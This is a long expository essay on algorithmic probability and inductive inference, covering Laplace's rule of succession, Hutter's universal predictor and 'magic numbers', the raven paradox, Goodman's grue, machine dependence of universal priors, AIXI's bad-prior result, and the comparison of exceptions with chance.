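Laplace's method spreads the prior evenly over the unknown chance of a sunrise, θ, and treats the days as independent. The probability of n sunrises in a row is then the average of θ^n over the interval from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). For n + 1 sunrises it is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of another sunrise, (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is known as Laplace's rule of succession. The probability of a failure is therefore 1/(n + 2).

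With 1,826,213 sunrises on record, the probability that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow is 1 in 1,826,215. Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), offered odds of 1,826,214 to one on a sunrise, but added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, note that many critics ignored this remark. One critic objected that the same rule gives a ten-year-old child a chance of 11/12 of living another year, and a man of eighty a chance of 81/82.

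An even prior gives "the sun always rises" a probability of zero, and no record of sunrises can raise it. Stating the hypothesis in terms of the record doesn't help. After n sunrises, the probability of k more in a row is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After 5,000 years of sunrises, the probability of another 5,000 years without a failure is only about one half, and the probability of an endless run is zero.

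A finite population gives an unsatisfactory answer too. If there are N ravens and the first n are black, the probability that all of them are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1). An ornithologist who has seen one per cent of all ravens, all of them black, would be about one per cent confident that every raven is black. Hutter objects that scientists firmly believe such generalizations after seeing a tiny fraction of the cases. Laplace's prior can confirm weaker claims. For example, after 1,826,213 sunrises, it is almost certain that θ is at least 0.99999. But Rathmanner and Hutter think it unreasonable to be certain that every general rule has exceptions.

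One remedy is to put half of the prior on θ = 1 ("always") and spread the other half evenly. After n sunrises, the probability of "always" is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 99 per cent after the first hundred. The probability of a failure on the next day is 1/(n + 2)^2, which is the probability that "always" is false, 1/(n + 2), times the probability of a failure in that case, also 1/(n + 2) by Laplace's rule. A single failure eliminates "always", and the predictions are the same as Laplace's from then on.

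| Predictor | Probability of failure after n sunrises | For n = 1,826,213 | Probability of "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/(n + 2) | 1 in 1.8 million | 0 |
| Half the prior on "always" | 1/(n + 2)^2 | 1 in 3.3 trillion | (n + 1)/(n + 2) |
| Universal predictor | 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor | about 1 in 790 million | tends to 1 |

The last row uses Hutter's upper bound K(n) ≤ log n + 2 log log n, which comes to 29.6 bits here. This figure leaves out the constants, which could easily be larger than the differences in the table. For large enough n, the constants no longer matter, and the universal predictor always assigns a failure more probability than the half-and-half prior does and, for most n, less than Laplace's rule does.

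A predictor can confirm that the sun will always rise only if it gives an endless run of sunrises positive probability, which requires its failure probabilities for all future days to have a finite sum. Laplace's rule gives failure probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity. Their squares, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, add up to about 0.64. The universal predictor's failure probabilities also have a finite sum, by Kraft's inequality.

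The half-and-half prior makes a special case of θ = 1, although values such as 0, 1/2 and 1/6 also seem to deserve some weight. We can't give positive weight to every real number, because there are uncountably many. Hutter instead gives a weight of 2^−K(θ) to every computable θ, which includes any value a person could specify.

This still treats the days as independent, which Hutter considers more than questionable for the sun. M doesn't assume independence, so it can also explain a failure with a program that names the day. Laplace's rule is one of the hypotheses in M's mixture, and it assigns a surprisal of 41.6 bits to 1,826,213 sunrises followed by a failure. Naming the day takes only about 30 bits. Ignoring constants, most of M's probability of failure therefore comes from programs that name the day, and very little comes from the hypothesis that the sun has an unknown but constant chance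 of failing each day.

### Magic numbers

Under Laplace's rule, the probability of failure falls a little every day. K(n) rises and falls as n increases, so the universal predictor's probability of failure spikes on days whose numbers have short descriptions. Hutter calls these numbers "magic numbers".

A program can name day 2^20 (day 1,048,576) by giving the exponent, 20, and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. The bound log n + 2 log log n gives about 9 bits for the number 20 and about 29 bits for an arbitrary day of similar size to 2^20. If we ignore the constants, the universal predictor therefore assigns a failure on day 2^20 about a million times the probability of one on the arbitrary day. Both descriptions contain the number 20, as the exponent in one and as the length of the day number in the other, but the arbitrary day's description also has to include the 20 binary digits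 themselves, which accounts for the 20-bit gap.

This looks like superstition, and Hutter admits that it looks odd. His first defence is that the probabilities of failure over all days have a finite total, so there can't be many large spikes. That is true, but it doesn't determine how the total is divided among the days. Another of Hutter's equations implies that the values of 2^−K(n) for all days from 2^20 up to 2^21 add up to about 2^−K(20), within a constant factor. Day 2^20 alone has about that much, so it accounts for roughly as much of the probability as the million days after it combined.

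Rathmanner and Hutter add that the probability of a failure is still almost negligible after a simple number of observations, such as 1,000,000, even if it is higher than after 982,093. Whether it is negligible depends on the constants. A 9-bit description alone would put the odds against a failure at several hundred to one, while 20 further bits of instructions would raise them to several hundred million to one. The spikes also shrink very slowly. By the same bound, naming day 2^40 takes only 1.6 bits more than naming day 2^20, so the spike at day 2^40, after three billion years of sunrises, is still about a third as high as the spike at day 2^20.

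Hutter's second defence is that some real events happen on simple dates or in simple numbers. He mentions the software problems people expected on 1 January 2000, solar eclipses, cell doubling in early embryos, and Fibonacci numbers in flower petals. He also cites evidence that numbers with low complexity are common on the web. These examples support a weaker conclusion than he needs. The date in 2000 mattered because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. It is a round number in the calendar those programs used, but has no special place in a count of days since the first sunrise. The frequency of round numbers on web pages reflects what people like to write down. Cell counts and petals follow regular sequences, so they show that simple rules are common in nature, not that rules break down at simple times.

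Hutter says that nothing exceptional happens on most simple dates. But the theorem holds for every n, so the spike at 2^21 remains however many earlier powers of two have passed without an exception. By Laplace's count, the sun had already risen on 21 days whose numbers are powers of two. This eliminates the hypothesis that the sun fails on every power of two, which was already wrong on day 1. The hypothesis that it fails only on day 2^21, however, has predicted every sunrise so far, so the record does not count against it.

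The third defence is that we rarely know the exact count. Nobody knows how many ravens ornithologists have seen, or on what day the sun first rose. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore propose averaging the prediction over the possible values of n, which smooths out the spikes.

Suppose we know the count only to within a thousand days, with every value in that range equally likely. The spike at 2^20 is then spread over those days, and each gets about a thousandth of it, which is still about a thousand times the probability of failure on an ordinary day. To bring it down to the ordinary level, the uncertainty would have to cover about a million days, or nearly 2,900 years. That much uncertainty may be reasonable for Laplace's sun, since he was guessing the age of the world, but not for a machine that counts its own cycles. The defence also relies on information about the observer that M doesn't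 have, since M always receives a record with a definite first symbol.

The finite total protects the predictor's overall accuracy. It doesn't give us a reason to expect trouble on day 2^20 in particular.

### Why certainty about "never" comes so slowly

After n sunrises, the probability that the sun will ever fail is at least the weight of any program that agrees with the record so far and prints a zero later. To get the best bound, we can pick the future day with the shortest description. If m(n) is the smallest value of K(N) among all numbers N from n upwards, this probability is at least a constant times 2^−m(n). Leike and Hutter (2015) derive this bound in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* as part of their work on black ravens.

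The probability that the sun will someday fail to rise can hardly fall while a day with a short description is still to come. Day 2^32 is day 4,294,967,296, and since 32 is 2^5, a program can name it with the number 5 and an instruction to apply powers of two twice. Between day two million and day four billion, the hypothesis that the sun fails to rise on day 2^32 keeps all of its prior weight. Later days such as 2^64 and 2^128 have descriptions that are hardly any longer.

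No positive, computable function that shrinks towards zero eventually stays above this doubt. Suppose someone writes a program for such a function g(n) and claims that after enough sunrises the doubt will always be below g(n). For each whole number k, let N be the first day on which g(N) is less than 2^−k. Given k, we can find N by running the program for each day in turn until the value falls below 2^−k. So naming the day after N takes only a constant number of bits more than naming k.

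After N sunrises, the hypothesis that the sun fails the next day still fits the record. Its weight is at least about 2^−K(k), and K(k) is at most log k + 2 log log k plus a constant. For k = 1,000, ignoring constants, this gives a doubt of about 1 in 100,000, but the claim about g requires a doubt below 2^−1000. The constant includes the length of the program for g, so the bound may not contradict the claim when k is small. But 2^−k shrinks far faster than 2^−K(k), so the claim is false for all large k.

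By contrast, the half-and-half prior leaves a doubt of 1/(n + 2), which is easy to compute. The universal predictor does become certain in the limit, but its approach to certainty is slower than any rate we could calculate in advance. Rathmanner and Hutter show that it also becomes certain that all ravens are black under any computable sampling process that never produces a non-black raven, even if the observations are not independent.

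This has little effect on most predictions about the next day, because 2^−K(n) is below 1/n for most n. Most of the doubt comes from distant days with short descriptions.

### Black ravens that count against the rule

When there are possible outcomes other than success and failure, an observation that fits a general rule can make the rule less probable. This contradicts Nicod's criterion, by which seeing an F that is a G always supports "all Fs are Gs".

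The criterion leads to a paradox due to the philosopher Carl Hempel. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green apple is neither black nor a raven, so by the criterion it supports the second statement, and therefore also the first. Some Bayesians accept this and say the apple supports the rule only slightly, because there are vastly more non-black things than ravens. Leike and Hutter reject the criterion instead.

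The observations come in four kinds: black ravens, non-black ravens, black things that aren't ravens, and non-black things that aren't ravens. H is the claim that no non-black raven ever appears. At any step, the programs that agree with the observations so far fall into five groups, with total weights A to E.

| | Wrong about the next observation | Right about it | Print nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
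| Never print a non-black raven | A | C | E |
| Print a non-black raven at some point | B | D | |

Before the observation, the probability of H is (A + C + E) divided by the sum of all five weights. Afterwards it is C/(C + D). Comparing the two fractions shows that the observation lowers the probability of H exactly when

D(A + E) > BC.

A black raven can lower the probability of H by eliminating programs that agree with H but predict a different observation. Leike and Hutter build a machine on which this happens at the first step. Apart from a small remainder that makes the machine universal, half of the prior goes to an endless series of non-black things that aren't ravens, a quarter to an endless series of black ravens, and a quarter to one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. H starts at about 3/4. Observing a black raven eliminates the first of these series, and H falls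 to about 1/2.

That machine was designed for the purpose, but their theorems hold for every reference machine. Suppose the record follows a computable rule under which only green apples appear. After a long time, H is close to certain. If a black raven then appears at step t, the only programs left are those that depart from the rule at t, and all of them need bits to specify t. Adding a second departure at t + 1, this time to a non-black raven, takes only a few more bits. Programs with both departures therefore make up at least a fixed share of those that remain, however late the black raven appears. The probability of H falls from nearly 1 to a value that does not approach 1 as t grows.

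A second, more surprising theorem is that the probability of H falls infinitely often even if every observation is a black raven. The cause is the programs in group E, which count in favour of H because they stop printing without ever producing a non-black raven. Leike and Hutter construct one that starts at a number n with a very short description and prints another raven for each step t as soon as it finds a description of t shorter than log t bits. At the first t that has no such description, it searches forever. Its length depends on n and hardly at all on t, so it has much more weight than a program that has to specify t. When another raven appears at that step, H loses this program's support.

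This second result depends on how we treat programs that get stuck. Rescaling M at every step so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1 removes group E. Then, for any computable record without non-black ravens, each new observation raises the probability of H from some point on. The result about the unexpected raven still holds after rescaling, so it is better evidence against Nicod's criterion. For observations drawn at random, Leike and Hutter's method gives no general answer. In their example, three permitted kinds of observation are equally likely, and whether the probability of H rises or falls can depend on the reference machine and on the draws.

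An example due to the statistician I. J. Good needs no universal prior. One possible world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven, which is about ten times as likely in the second world. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the probability that all ravens are black drops from 50 to about 9 per cent.

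Good's example assumes that we know a lot about the two worlds. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) reports that Hempel wanted to consider the criterion without background information, and argues that with unrestricted background knowledge one can refute any rule of induction. Leike and Hutter's results only partly meet Hempel's condition. The drop at the first step requires no earlier observations, but it relies on a specially built machine. The theorem about the unexpected raven holds for any machine, but only after a long record of observations, which is itself background information.

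## How the penalty depends on language and background knowledge

All the bit counts so far come from languages in which the base rule is short and the exception is an addition to it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that a different vocabulary can reverse this. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before time t, or blue and not observed before t. "Bleen" is the same with the two colours exchanged. Every emerald observed before t has been green, and therefore also grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that the first emerald found after t will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

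No emerald changes colour under this definition. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses a looser version, in which emeralds are green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. If the record lists the colour of each emerald when someone first observes it, both versions predict the same record.

| Hypothesis | In green and blue | In grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | always green | grue before t, bleen from then on |
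| All emeralds are grue | green before t, blue from then on | always grue |

With green and blue as the basic words, the grue hypothesis is special-cased and has to name t. With grue and bleen, the green hypothesis does. Suppose that naming t takes 30 bits. The claim that program length solves Goodman's problem then has three premises:

1. Until t, both hypotheses give every observation probability 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.
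2. The prior odds are 2 to the power of the difference in program length.
3. The shortest program for grue is about 30 bits longer than the shortest program for green.

It follows that before t we should favour green by about a billion to one. Premise 1 is Bayes' rule and premise 2 is the definition of the prior, but premise 3 is true only on some reference machines. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) compares two Python programs. Printing 0 forever takes two lines, and printing ten 0s followed by 1s takes six. In a language whose basic instruction prints 0 ten times and 1 from then on, the second program would be shorter. Neth calls such machines "gruesome" and asks for a principled reason to prefer a "natural" one.

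One proposed reason is that "grue" mentions a time and "green" doesn't. But a native speaker of the other language would say that "green" means grue before t and bleen afterwards. A better reason is that an observer needs a clock to recognise grue things, while a camera can detect green without one. This concerns what observers have to do and not just which words they have. But this reason relies on our knowledge of cameras, including the assumption that they will respond to green light after t as they did before. We learned that by induction, so we can't use it to justify induction.

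Even when the machine is fixed, the penalty depends on how observations of emeralds are encoded as bits. If 1 stands for grue and 0 for bleen, the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue becomes an endless string of ones, which has a short program on any ordinary machine.

### What a change of machine can cancel

The invariance theorem limits how much the exception penalty can depend on the choice of machine. Let c be the combined length in bits of two translator programs, one for each direction between the machines. Changing machines can lengthen the base rule by at most the length of one translator and shorten the special-cased hypothesis by at most the length of the other. The penalty therefore changes by at most c bits, and the prior odds by at most a factor of 2^c. If c is 10, changing machines can eliminate a 10-bit penalty, but it can't reduce a 1,000-bit penalty below 990 bits.

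For grue, the same instruction, to exchange the colours from t onwards, translates in both directions. It takes about 30 bits each way, so c is about 60, which is just enough to turn a 30-bit penalty on grue into a 30-bit penalty on green.

*Law without law* (2017) follows the usual practice of picking an arbitrary universal machine at the start. This works well for long strings, but Hutter's figure of 100 bits for the constant in the invariance theorem is larger than every penalty we have calculated so far for a single-day exception, so the theorem guarantees nothing about those penalties.

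More data from before t doesn't help, because green and grue fit all of it equally well. The penalty for an exception tomorrow does grow with the record, since the day's number gets longer, but extremely slowly. By Hutter's bound on K(n), ignoring constants, naming the next day can't take 100 bits until there are about 10^26 days on record.

Sterkenburg points out that how much the theorem guarantees depends on whether we choose the machines or the record first. For two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol approach each other as the record grows, but for a fixed record, we can choose machines whose complexities differ by as much as we like. Suppose two machines assign a record probabilities that differ by a factor of 2^100. That is a factor of about 1.07 per symbol if the record has 1,000 symbols, but 1,024 per symbol if it has ten.

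The bound on prediction errors has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the bound allows an error at each of the first m steps.

### Machines with a built-in exception

It is easy to build a computer that favours a particular exception. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal computer and a string s of a million coin tosses, which has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 on that computer. He defines a second computer that prints s if its program is 0. If the program starts with 1, the second computer ignores that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. The second computer is still universal, and every other program is only one bit longer than before. But s now has a probability of at least 1/2.

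We can do the same with the sun by letting the program 0 print a sunrise for every day except day 1,826,214. The hypothesis with the exception then takes one bit, and "the sun rises every day" takes one bit more than it does on the ordinary machine.

Müller tried to show formally that such computers are unnatural. His second computer can imitate the first with one extra bit, whereas the first needs a million bits to imitate the second. Perhaps unnatural computers are generally hard to imitate. To test this, he fed random bits to a universal computer one at a time. After each bit, the way the computer processes the rest of its input defines another computer, so the bits trace a random walk from computer to computer, avoiding any that aren't universal. If a long walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer, that share could serve as the computer's weight, and a weighted average over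 all computers would give a probability that doesn't depend on any one of them.

No such stable shares exist. Müller constructs a chain of universal computers in which each imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters this chain, which he compares to a computer virus, may never leave it.

A second proof explains the failure better. It renames the output strings by any computable rule that gives each string exactly one new name. Renaming the outputs of every computer does not change how the computers imitate one another, so a computer and its renamed version must have equal weight. Each string then has the same probability as infinitely many others, which is possible only if all of them have probability zero. Some restricted sets of computers do have stable shares, but renaming turns each of these sets into another that is equally justified.

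Swapping green and blue from position t onwards is a renaming of this kind. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the machine-dependence will fail for the same reason. His proof applies to methods that treat all renamings alike, so someone could still prefer "green", but the reason would have to come from something other than program length.

Leike and Hutter call Müller's attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. They also consider accepting only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine, but this just moves the problem to choosing the reference machine.

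Leike and Hutter's own results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior over environments. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. They pick any computable policy and define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. They then choose a prior that gives this environment a share of 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight, or about 99.9 per cent for ε = 1/1000. The expected reward for departing from the policy is then less than ε, so the agent follows the policy as long as the expected reward for doing so is more than ε.

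The threat is an exception clause that applies only when the agent departs from the policy. A predictor on a gruesome machine discovers its mistake when t arrives and the next emerald is green, but this agent never does, because only a departure could reveal the mistake and the agent avoids departing. While it follows the policy, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so the odds between them never change.

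In one example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy predicts only every third bit correctly. The agent follows the policy and does worse than random guessing. If it cared only about the next reward, it would predict well, because the threat of later punishment would have no effect.

This machine need not be very different from an ordinary one. It can simulate the ordinary machine with about −log ε extra bits, or about ten bits for ε = 1/1000. A program that simulates it on the ordinary machine must describe the policy, ε and the ordinary machine, so it can also be fairly short if the policy is something like "do nothing". A second construction scrambles the agent's actions so that all policies have the same expected reward over a lifetime of m steps. But the resulting machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, so it is easier to dismiss as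 unnatural.

### What Occam's razor adds

Sterkenburg doubts that the success of universal prediction has much to do with simplicity. This challenges the argument that machines with built-in exceptions should be rejected because they violate Occam's razor, which the success of universal prediction is said to support.

Suppose we fill the program tape by tossing a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 3/4. The program 111 then has a weight of 27/64 and 000 has a weight of 1/64, although they are equally long. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that, across all the universal machines compatible with the biased coin, this still produces the same family of priors as a fair coin. The same holds for any computable source of random bits that gives each individual infinite sequence probability zero. The same universal prior can therefore weight programs by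 length on one machine and by something else on another.

Sterkenburg instead attributes the predictor's success to its giving some positive weight to every hypothesis in a very large class. Because the predictor's mixture includes H's probability multiplied by its weight w(H), the mixture's total surprisal can exceed that of H by at most −log w(H) bits, whatever the weights are. If the sun fails to rise on one named day, a predictor that gave this hypothesis a weight of 2^−34 loses at most 34 bits relative to it, and one that gave it a weight of 1/2 loses at most one bit. Both predictors eventually succeed, so their success gives no reason to prefer the one that gave the smaller weight.

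Sterkenburg points out that every computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so favours what is simple by that measure. Advice to give simpler hypotheses more weight therefore doesn't rule out any computable predictor unless someone explains which measures are legitimate.

A weaker form of the penalty survives without such an explanation. A gruesome machine can have short programs for a switch from green to blue at a few chosen times, but switches at nearly all other times must still be improbable, because the weights have a finite sum on every machine. Arbitrary exceptions are therefore improbable on average under every universal prior, though the penalty on a particular exception depends on the machine.

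### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of universal priors usually answer the objection about machine-dependence by saying that the priors converge. For any two universal machines, the probability of a record under one machine's prior is at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the other's. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up properly, the two priors therefore agree on which events have probability zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that when two priors agree in this way, their greatest disagreement about any future event shrinks to zero as data accumulate. This holds with probability 1 according to both priors, though not on every possible sequence.

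Critics object that no program can compute a universal prior. A standard answer is that a program can approximate one by stopping the search for shorter programs after a fixed time.

Neth argues that these answers conflict, because computable approximations need not converge. His proof uses a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable prior p, a program can build a sequence by calculating at each step which symbol is more likely under p and then writing the other one. p never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it assigns the whole sequence probability zero. But because the sequence is computable, a different computable prior can give it positive probability. The two priors then differ on which events have probability zero, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

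The simplest case is the prior that treats every symbol as a fair coin toss. If 0 stands for green, Putnam's construction produces an endless run of green emeralds, and after a million of them this prior still gives a probability of 1/2 that the next one is green. Sterkenburg observes that any computable method, which includes this prior, counts as an approximation to a universal prior for a suitable choice of machine and computing limits.

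Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that the disagreement can even grow. If p gives positive probability to something to which p′ gives probability zero, then p also gives positive probability to a future in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. Neth concludes that defenders must choose between relying on convergence, which leaves them with a prior that nobody can use, and relying on approximation, in which case the difference between natural and gruesome machines may never disappear.

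We could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Neth replies that these approximations would all exclude some of the same computable sequences in advance, but a universal prior was attractive because it excludes none.

Another reply, which Neth credits to a referee, is that an agent could hold the universal prior itself and use computable approximations only as tools to calculate and report its probabilities. Neth accepts that this would avoid the problem if an agent could hold such a prior, but he finds it plausible that a physical agent can only represent and act on a computable one.

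Sterkenburg (2026) accepts that approximations need not converge and raises a further problem about when to stop computing. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and therefore not universal. If no program could make the decision, we can't really carry out the approximation. More computing also doesn't always bring us closer to the right prediction. A program can approximate M(x) from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such values, so its approximations can move away from the correct value before they settle.

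He proves this by constructing a record full of exceptions. Suppose a program could approximate the predictor's probabilities from below. We could then print 1s until the program shows that the probability of another 1 is above 1/2, insert a 0, and repeat. The resulting record would be computable, but the predictor would give every inserted 0 a probability below 1/2. This is impossible, because on any computable record, the probability a universal predictor gives to the actual next symbol approaches 1.

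The dilemma applies to priors meant to cover every computable pattern. It matters much less if we only want to compare a rule with its exceptions. A program can list the hypotheses "always green" and "green before t, blue from then on" for every t. Any two computable priors that give positive weight to everything on this list, and to nothing else, assign probability zero to the same events, so their predictions converge. However, neither prior can learn a pattern outside the list.

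### Background knowledge and cheap pointers

An agent's background knowledge also changes these penalties. If y is that knowledge, the penalty for an exception E is K(E|y), or strictly K(E|H, y), since the base rule H is also available.

Background knowledge can make the description of a base rule so short that the rule with an exception has a higher prior than a rival rule without one. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, someone walking down a street sees houses numbered 1, 2, 3 and 5. These could be the first prime numbers (if we count 1 as a prime), which would need no exception. But a person who has seen many streets may find it more plausible that the houses are numbered in the ordinary way and that number 4 is missing for some unknown reason.

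Background knowledge can also shorten the description of the exception. Suppose an agent considers the hypothesis that the sun will fail to rise on day 2,604,817. This number has 22 binary digits, so the code that puts the length first needs 34 bits for it. Now suppose the agent has read a prophecy in which this is the only date. The program can replace the number with an instruction to look up the date in the prophecy. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the prior odds against the exception fall from about 17 billion to one to about a thousand to one.

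A pointer is only cheap if the date stands out in what the agent has read:

| Where the agent has seen the date | Bits to specify it |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 34 |
| The only date in the prophecy | 10 |
| One of 8 dates in the prophecy | 13 |
| One of 1,000 dates in an almanac | 20 |
| One of a million dates in a library | 30 |

Each bit count for a date that appears in a text includes 10 bits for the instruction to look it up. If the agent has to give the date's position among a billion characters of text, the position alone takes about 30 bits, so pointing to the date takes more bits than writing it out.

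The prophecy makes the exception easier to state without making it true. A program that produces both the text of the prophecy and the record of sunrises under the base rule needs the date once, to print the text. If the sun fails on the same day by coincidence, the program needs the date a second time, which adds 34 bits. Storing the date once and using it for both the text and the sun adds only 10 bits. The 24-bit saving therefore comes entirely from programs in which the text and the sun are connected.

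The 10 bits measure how briefly a program can state such a connection, not whether anything in the world could produce it. An astronomer's table of eclipses is connected to the sky through the astronomer's calculations, and its earlier predictions have come true. The prophecy has no such record. If the agent has also read a thousand prophecies that failed, the rule "the sun fails on prophesied days" is already false, so a program must single out this prophecy from the others, which can take another 10 bits.

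Background knowledge can also bring the description lengths on two machines closer together. If y contains the translators between the machines, each program can point to a translator instead of including it, so c shrinks to the length of two pointers. This doesn't solve Goodman's problem, because a text that contains the translator between green and grue also contains t, which gives grue a short description on the ordinary machine too. Anyone who has read *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* can specify 1 January 2030 as the date in its example about emeralds. That shortens the reader's description of the hypothesis that emeralds found from then on will be blue, although nothing about emeralds has changed.

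## Updating on a rare observation

Suppose we observe something that had a very low probability under the base rule. We can keep the rule and attribute the observation to chance, or we can add an exception that makes the observation certain. Keeping the rule leaves the program's length unchanged, but the observation retains its full surprisal of s bits. Adding the exception removes that surprisal but lengthens the program by the number of bits needed to encode the exception.

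As before, the more probable hypothesis is the one with the smaller sum of program length and surprisal, a comparison that Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive from Bayes' rule. Here the two sums are

chance: K(H) + s

exception: K(H) + exception cost.

The rest of the record has the same surprisal under both hypotheses, so it drops out of the comparison, and so does K(H). This leaves

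posterior odds of the exception over chance = 2^(s − exception cost) = 2^(description gain).

Whether a rare observation favours an exception over chance depends on both the observation's surprisal and the length of the exception. A surprisal of 30 bits favours a 20-bit exception, but a 40-bit exception would still be about a thousand times less probable than chance.

### Ordinary outcomes of independent trials

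If a machine draws one of 1,024 numbered balls every day for a million days, each draw has a surprisal of 10 bits. An exception clause has to specify the day, which takes about 20 bits, and usually the ball, which takes another 10. The gain is −20 bits, or odds of about a million to one in favour of chance. With 2^1000 balls, each draw would have a surprisal of 1,000 bits, but specifying the ball would also take about 1,000 bits, so the gain would still be −20 bits.

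The same holds when the outcomes have unequal probabilities. A program that contains the base rule can calculate these probabilities and build a code in which an outcome with a surprisal of s bits has a codeword of about s bits. If t is the number of the trial, the exception cost is therefore at most K(t|H) + s + c for some constant c, and

description gain ≥ −K(t|H) − c.

After the draw, the remaining penalty on the special-cased hypothesis is therefore at most about the number of bits needed to specify the trial. Before the draw, the clauses for that day, one for each ball, had a combined probability about a millionth that of the base rule. After an ordinary draw, only one clause fits, and it is still about a millionth as probable as the base rule, so the draw doesn't change how much we should suspect that something interfered with the machine that day.

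The suspicion is stronger when the ball drawn has a short description. If the machine draws ball 1, and a program can name that ball in 2 bits, the gain is −12 bits instead of −20, so chance is still the more probable explanation by about 4,000 to one.

### How often chance looks like an exception

A fair process sometimes produces a record that looks rigged. Vitányi and Li accept that their method will not select a true hypothesis if the data happen not to look random under it. The bound from Gács's notes limits the probability that this happens in a single record, and a similar bound covers a whole series of trials.

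Let E be the exception that writes outcome x at trial t into the rule. Its gain is −log P(x|H) − K(E|H), so

2^gain = 2^−K(E|H) / P(x|H).

Now suppose that the base rule is true, and take the average of this quantity over the possible outcomes of trial t. Outcome x occurs with probability P(x|H), which cancels the denominator and leaves 2^−K(E|H). The average is therefore the sum of 2^−K(E|H) over all outcomes x. If we also add up the averages for all trials, the total runs over every exception of this kind, and Kraft's inequality limits it to 1:

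average of Σ 2^gain, summed over all trials, ≤ 1.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 reaches 2^k with probability at most 2^−k, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. So the probability that chance ever produces a gain of k bits or more in an endless series of trials is at most 2^−k. This bound holds up to a constant factor, because the true exception cost can be a fixed number of bits lower than K(E|H). *Relations between randomness deficiencies* (2016) uses the same step to turn bounds on averages into bounds on probabilities.

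A hypothesis that makes an exception for one trial must specify which trial, and this lengthens its program. In a million flips of a fair coin, there is about a 38 per cent chance of at least one run of 20 heads. Such a run has a surprisal of 20 bits, but specifying the flip where it starts also takes about 20 bits, so a hypothesis that makes an exception for the run gains nothing over the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Statisticians make a similar correction when they run many tests on the same data.

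Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, calls surprisal minus complexity the "randomness deficiency" of an outcome. He shows that no other test that has the same guarantee and can be approximated from below by a program is more sensitive by more than a fixed number of bits. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) gives the corresponding result for infinite sequences.

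An observer might also check the whole record after every flip and raise the alarm at the most suspicious moment. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) cites a formula by Gács that covers this case. For fair flips, the sum of 2^(n − K(first n flips)) over all n has a finite average, so choosing the moment can raise the false-alarm rate by at most a constant factor.

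### Coins

Like the program that stored 1,000 coin tosses, a clause that stores an arbitrary run of 100 fair flips gains nothing over chance.

In *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly*, Gurevich and Passmore (2011) compare two records of 41 coin flips. One is an irregular mixture of heads and tails, and the other is all heads except for the last flip. Both have a probability of 2^−41, but only the second makes us suspect cheating, which they attribute to its simple specification. Quisani, a fictional questioner in their paper, objects that "all tosses but the last one came up heads" has 41 characters, as many as the record has flips. The objection looks even stronger in bits, because the phrase takes about 195 bits at 4.75 bits per character (for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space), while the record takes 41.

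However, a program can describe the flips without spelling out English words. If it is given the number of flips, it can specify the position of the single tail in log₂ 41, or about 5.4, bits. With 10 bits of instructions, the description takes about 15 bits and the gain is about 26, before subtracting the bits needed to locate the 41 flips in any longer record.

Gurevich and Passmore also discuss a real case. Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey, drew lots for the top line on the ballot, and Democrats won 40 of the 41 draws. With an even chance on each draw, the probability of at least 40 wins is about 1 in 52 billion. The state's Supreme Court suggested changes to the procedure but did not order them, and Caputo escaped punishment.

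Suppose a new coin lands heads on its first 100 flips, and an instruction that replaces the fair-coin rule takes 10 bits. The number 100 takes 15 bits in the code that puts the length first.

| Hypothesis | Extra program bits | Surprisal of 100 heads | Total | Probability of heads on flip 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |
| The first 100 flips land heads, the rest are fair | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1/2 |
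| The coin has two heads | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Both alternatives have a huge gain over chance, so that alone isn't enough to choose between them. The two-headed coin's program is 15 bits shorter than the special run's because it doesn't include where the heads stop. That makes the two-headed coin about 33,000 times as probable, and the probability of tails on the next flip is only about 1 in 65,000.

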